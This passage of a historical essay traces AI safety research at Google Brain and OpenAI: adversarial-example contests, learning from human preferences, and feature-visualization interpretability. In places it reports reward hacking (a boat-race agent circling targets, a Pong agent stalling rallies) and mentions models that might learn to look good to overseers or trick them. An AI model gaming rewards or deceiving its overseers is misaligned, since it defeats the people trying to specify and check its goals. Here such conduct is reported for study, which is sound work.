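Brown and colleagues expected people to doubt that anyone could win, because existing systems made confident mistakes after tiny changes to a picture, and a defence against one attack often failed against another. So they made the task easy in every way except the attacks. There were only two classes, unclear pictures didn't count, and a program could abstain on every attack picture. They conceded that a system free of confident mistakes might be possible only for a limited set of unambiguous tasks. The main contest never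 opened, so it is not known whether the task was easy enough for anyone to win.

Gilmer and colleagues had criticized other researchers for not starting with an actual product and the people who attack it, and the same criticism can also be made of the contest. Its attackers were free to choose their pictures, which was realistic, but nobody has a reason to pass off a bird as a bicycle, and real attackers seldom get a complete copy of the system.

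Brown and colleagues designed the contest because they wanted programs that made no confident mistakes, not because they were trying to protect a product. They gave attackers full access because a program whose mistakes are merely hard to find doesn't meet that standard. Olsson told Wiblin that a real system was very unlikely to fail because someone had changed every pixel slightly, but she considered this a valuable toy problem for developing better methods. She wrote as catherio (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, that adversarial examples are a proof of concept, enough to establish that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake.

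That is a good reason to worry about adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that a contest is the best way to fix them. Six months after Google announced the contest, Goodfellow himself suggested a different approach in *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019). He recommended models that change each time they run, which would make it harder for an attacker to find one mistake and use it repeatedly. The contest's rules would have given such a model little credit for this, because a single confident mistake was enough to lose.

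### Image models since the contest

Some Brain researchers also helped to organise a separate contest under the old rules in 2018. In AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, attackers competed to make the smallest change that would fool a classifier.

Others took up the idea of attacks without a size limit. Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a similar contest with many more image categories, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021). The same year, Google asked the public to search its Open Images collection, the source of Brain's birds and bicycles, for unaltered photos that classifiers get wrong (Android Police, *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels*, 2021). Google's new contest covered 24 labels, and entrants looked for objects that were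 rare or appeared in a confusing setting. Because the photos came from ordinary life, this contest was much closer to the accidents in "Concrete Problems".

By 2025 nobody had a general solution even to the toy problem of small pixel changes, and researchers were still publishing poorly tested defences. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, one of the contest's designers, said that making a classifier label a cat as guacamole "is not a real threat", but that it pointed to something fundamental about all machine learning models. Hundreds or thousands of papers on defences had followed.

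Much of the field has since moved to language models and systems that combine language with vision. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which entrants attacked AI agents that interpret driving scenes. A mistake in that task could injure someone, so the contest has a much clearer connection to safety than telling birds from bicycles did. But it still faces Gilmer and colleagues' question of why an attacker would go to so much trouble when knocking over a stop sign is easier.

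## What the Google authors did next

Amodei had left Brain two years before it proposed its bird-and-bicycle contest in September 2018. At OpenAI, he kept working on the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Olah spent his last years at Brain on transparency, which the paper had mentioned only among its related topics, and left Google in 2018.

### Amodei's move to OpenAI

Amodei joined OpenAI in about July 2016, as he recalled to Wiblin a year later. He introduced himself as a Brain researcher in his talk on 27 June, and on 31 August Conn told her listeners that he had "recently moved". He therefore left Google within a few weeks of the paper's release.

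He told Wiblin that OpenAI had several very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research. He did not complain about Google. He also had a family connection to OpenAI. In Anthropic's founders' conversation, a speaker who is evidently his sister Daniela recalls introducing him to Greg Brockman, her former boss at the payments company Stripe, when Brockman was starting OpenAI.

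OpenAI had about 55 staff by July 2017 and concentrated on reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the hypothetical accidents in the 2016 paper. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. Schulman also worked at OpenAI, so half of the paper's authors were now there. Amodei still had to persuade many of his new colleagues that concrete work on safety was already possible.

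One of his early projects was Universe, software that let agents play thousands of browser games. He hoped to use it to study distributional shift, by training an agent on one racing game and seeing how it misbehaved in another. The software was too awkward for machine learning experiments, and OpenAI had scaled it back by the time he spoke to Wiblin. But it did produce a case of reward hacking in a boat race, where the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. Hitting them also made the boat go faster. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race.

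Goals like this one became his team's main concern. He explained to jefftk in July 2017 that an intelligent system has to predict what will happen, act on its predictions and pursue complicated goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, because the goal is easy to write down in tasks like Go or handwriting recognition. If work on goals fell too far behind, people would have little practice at specifying complicated goals by the time they built very capable systems.

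The team later worked on a wider range of problems. Microsoft Research's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* lists safe exploration, interpretability, and involving people in training agents among its topics.

### Learning a goal from people's choices

In June 2017 the OpenAI team and three DeepMind researchers published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues), which describes a method for training an agent without giving it a reward function. The method is meant for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it or demonstrate it. For example, few people could program a score for a graceful backflip, and nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do one. A person also can't watch all of an agent's practice, which may take thousands of hours. The 2016 paper called this problem scalable oversight.

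Their method uses a second neural network, called a reward model, which learns to predict what the person wants. Four things happen during training:

1. The agent acts, and the reward model gives each moment a predicted reward. The agent learns to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can.
2. The program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
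3. The person chooses the better clip or calls it a tie. If the person can't compare the clips, the program discards the pair.
4. The reward model adjusts itself to fit the choices so far.

The steps run at the same time, so people keep seeing clips of whatever the agent has most recently learned to do.

The reward model has to turn choices into numbers. Let *R*₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and *R*₂ the sum over the second. The model then predicts that

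probability of choosing clip 1 = *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂),

where *e* is about 2.718. If the clips have summed rewards of 3 and 1, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

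Training adjusts the model so that its predictions match people's choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In this example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second, in which case training changes the model's predicted rewards much more.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to about 0.84 and limits the effect of mistaken answers on the model. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the choices and averaged their predictions. The program prioritised pairs on which the three disagreed most, so that people spent their time on the doubtful cases.

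### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The team tested the method on tasks that already had a score but hid the score from the agent, so they could use it to measure how well the agent had learned what people wanted. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human choices were between half as efficient and just as efficient as choices generated automatically from the true reward. But on a task with a four-legged robot, human choices worked better, apparently because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

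The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Agents trained on human choices usually did about as well as those trained on the same number of automatic ones, or slightly worse. On Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on automatic choices never matched ordinary training, though they improved a good deal. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human choices beat ordinary training. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom scores, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

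In Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

The team also taught agents behaviours that had no score to measure them. One robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another learned to run on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

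Perhaps the most useful failure came when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on forever, because the reward model had learned only part of the goal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had pointed out that a frozen reward function can no longer improve, and the Pong agent illustrates this weakness.

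These results are strong evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence of how reliably it works. Each result with human judges came from a single run, and members of the team made the judgements for two of the robot tasks and all the new behaviours. The low cost is easier to accept. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

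### What changed from the 2016 proposal

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed much the same experiment. Christiano and colleagues used both pole balancing and Atari games, but went straight to human judges, which the 2016 plan had left until last.

They also departed from the 2016 plan in what the agent could see. Under that plan, the agent would see its true reward some of the time and look for easily observed signs of it, perhaps by learning to read the score on the screen. The 2017 agents never saw the true reward, and the team blacked out the on-screen score so the agents couldn't learn to read it. People also compared clips instead of scoring them, because the team found comparisons much easier to make consistently. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

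The 2016 paper predicted that an agent would learn faster if it could choose which moments people judged. The 2017 results only partly support this, because on some tasks, choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

The method needs far less human judgement, with people seeing less than 1 per cent of what the agent does, but it doesn't make each judgement any easier. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described a harder case, in which a user would need hours to inspect a robot's work, and two seconds of video won't help with that. Q\*bert shows that even a simple game can be too hard to judge from a short clip. When Amodei described the work to Wiblin, he claimed only "one little bit of progress" and mentioned systems that trick their overseers as one of the problems it left open.

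This paper was a follow-up by any of the standards applied to Brain's papers. It shares two authors with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", cites it twice and aims to address the same concern. Amodei told Wiblin that some of his colleagues said they now saw what he had meant by safety work, while others thought the paper was ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to more powerful systems.

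In 2020 a team that included Amodei and Christiano used comparisons to train a language model to summarise text, and OpenAI later used much the same method to train models to follow instructions. In 2026 learning from preferences is still a standard part of training chatbots, usually alongside judgements from other AI models and rewards that a program can check.

### Olah's pictures of neurons

Olah worked at Brain from 2014 to 2018, according to IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah*, which fits the four years given in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He continued the research behind DeepDream but wanted to find out what individual parts of a network respond to.

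In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert studied GoogLeNet, a close relative of the network Google had put in its photo app. They started with a picture of random noise and picked a neuron, one of the network's units. Their program calculated how a slight change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, or how strongly it responds. It then changed all the pixels to raise the activation, and repeated the process 2,560 times. For most of their pictures, they raised the activation of a whole channel, a set of neurons that detect the same thing in different parts of an image.

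In its simplest form, this produces more noise. The program finds fine patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in photographs, and these seem closely related to adversarial examples. Olah and his co-authors removed most of them by slightly shifting, rotating and resizing the picture before each step, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. They also changed how the program measured the size of a step, so that it tended to alter fine detail less.

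Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that the early layers of the network detect edges, and later ones build these into textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally whole objects.

A single picture can still mislead. One, with eyes and a curved outline, seemed to show that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then used the program to generate several pictures that all excited the neuron but differed from one another. Some had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed that the neuron responded to fur, although it also responded to a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

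Other neurons had no simple description, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. The researchers concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. They also tried random combinations of neurons, which often produced meaningful pictures too, though less often than single neurons did. A picture that makes sense to people is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron as a distinct concept. It also doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. Olah and his co-authors wrote that the technique would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself.

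### From neurons to decisions

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, tried to connect the pictures to the network's answers. They labelled each neuron with its picture, so that a reader would see a floppy ear where there had been only a number. Then they estimated how much each detector had contributed to the final label:

contribution = activation × change in the label's score for each extra unit of activation.

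Suppose a photo contains a puppy and a kitten, and the floppy-ear detector has an activation of 4. One more unit of activation would raise the score for "Labrador retriever" by 0.5 and lower the score for "tiger cat" by 0.25. The detector then contributes 2 to the Labrador score and −1 to the cat score, which raises the Labrador score by 3 relative to the cat score.

The calculation assumes that every unit of activation matters equally. If the first unit had raised the Labrador score by 3 and each of the others by 0.5, the detector's real contribution would be 4.5, more than twice the estimate. Olah and his co-authors acknowledged that recent research had found many such methods unreliable. They trusted their own method most between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear.

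Another problem was that a network has tens of thousands of neurons, too many for anyone to look through. The researchers combined neurons that tended to fire together into a few groups, but they had to calculate new groups for every photo. An explanation of one photo was not a general rule about the network, and they called their displays "speculative".

They also suggested an unusual use for this work, which was to let people see how a model reaches its decisions and give feedback on its reasons. People who judge only an agent's behaviour may miss subtle bias, or a bad habit that never causes trouble during training. The article cites the 2017 work on human preferences at this point, and warns that a model trained this way might learn to look good in the display while continuing to do something else.

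### Whether transparency counts as follow-up

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* meets two parts of the test used for Brain's other papers. It shares an author, Olah, with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and it closes with the hope that interpretability will help people build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". Its acknowledgements thank Amodei, Christiano, Daniel Dewey and others for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. Neither it nor *Feature Visualization* cites the 2016 paper. *Feature Visualization* says less about safety, though it also thanks Amodei.

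Olah would probably have done this research without the 2016 paper. DeepDream came out in 2015, and one of his co-authors began making the demonstrations behind the 2018 article that same year. The paper may have influenced how Olah described the research's purpose. It covered transparency only briefly, and Amodei mistakenly told Wiblin that it had not discussed the subject.

He called transparency an urgent area for research, but he couldn't yet see how it would make systems safer. A network has more units than anyone can examine, and somebody would have to find a way to use the information about them to correct bad behaviour.

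The cat-and-car neuron was an early sign of a larger difficulty. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when he and Olah applied the same approach to language models at Anthropic, most neurons looked like an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The company's researchers later used another technique to find combinations of neurons with clearer meanings, and identified more than 30 million in one medium-sized model. They used AI to label these combinations, which at least partly addresses his worry about reading so many units. Amodei acknowledges that a gap remains between this kind of understanding and practical safety.

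Google's announcements were narrower than the research articles, as they had been in 2016. In its post on the 2018 article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) compare the method to an MRI scan and call the findings exciting, but they don't mention safety. The post on *Feature Visualization* doesn't mention safety either.

### Distill

Both articles appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped found. 80,000 Hours dates the journal's founding to 2018, but that must be too late, because Distill published *Feature Visualization* in November 2017.

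Olah complained of "research debt" in science. He compared reaching the frontier of a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes higher by piling new results on top. Researchers take pride in the climb, but he told 80,000 Hours that it is often long only because nobody has explained the ideas well. Distill was meant to reward people for good explanations, and its articles let readers experiment with the diagrams.

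Olah couldn't oversee the journal's review of his own work, so colleagues at Brain did. Ian Goodfellow handled *Feature Visualization*, and Justin Gilmer was the editor for the 2018 article. Both also worked on adversarial examples, so Brain's researchers in that field and in interpretability knew each other's work well.

### What the departures meant for Brain

Dan Mané did much less safety research. He was still at Google in December 2017, when he was second author of *Adversarial Patch*, a paper about a sticker that makes a classifier label images as a toaster.

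Amodei's departure was probably Brain's biggest loss. Within a year, working with Christiano at OpenAI, he had produced the most direct test of the 2016 agenda. In July 2017 he told Wiblin that OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams. When Wiblin asked which organisations he would recommend working at, Amodei said that those two probably focused most on reinforcement learning and spent the most time thinking about AGI. He described Brain as more decentralised, with a wider range of topics, and named only Olah as someone there who was thinking about safety.

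Olah also left Google for OpenAI, where he led the interpretability team until December 2020, when he left to help start Anthropic. His reasons for joining OpenAI are unclear, though it may have been enough that Amodei, Christiano and Schulman were all there by then. Some of his collaborators also moved. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) lists OpenAI as the employer of Olah, Ludwig Schubert and Shan Carter, three of the seven people who wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The two leaders of the bird-and-bicycle contest left as well, Tom Brown for OpenAI and Catherine Olsson for Open Philanthropy.

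The work arguably continued at Brain under other names. Gilmer and Goodfellow were studying robustness, and other researchers worked on privacy and fairness. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes similar research by Been Kim, Gilmer and colleagues at Google, who measured how much a network's answer depended on a concept that a person had chosen. Google researchers also worked with OpenAI on activation atlases, maps of what a network can detect, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chris Olah*. Olah's 2018 article thanks Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado for a supportive environment, so Brain's leaders don't seem to have driven anyone out.

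People also moved in the other direction, since Brown and Olsson had both worked at OpenAI before they came to Brain.

This case is convincing about what Brain studied, but less convincing about why. A researcher who works on robustness or privacy for its own sake has no particular reason to ask whether the result would make a powerful agent safer. Amodei and Olah had made that question part of their job, and Brain had few people to replace them. This fits Olsson's remark in 2018 that very little was happening at Brain under the name of AI safety.

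Amodei still recommended Brain's residency programme to Wiblin's listeners as a way into machine learning for people from other fields, and mentioned that several residents had later applied to OpenAI.
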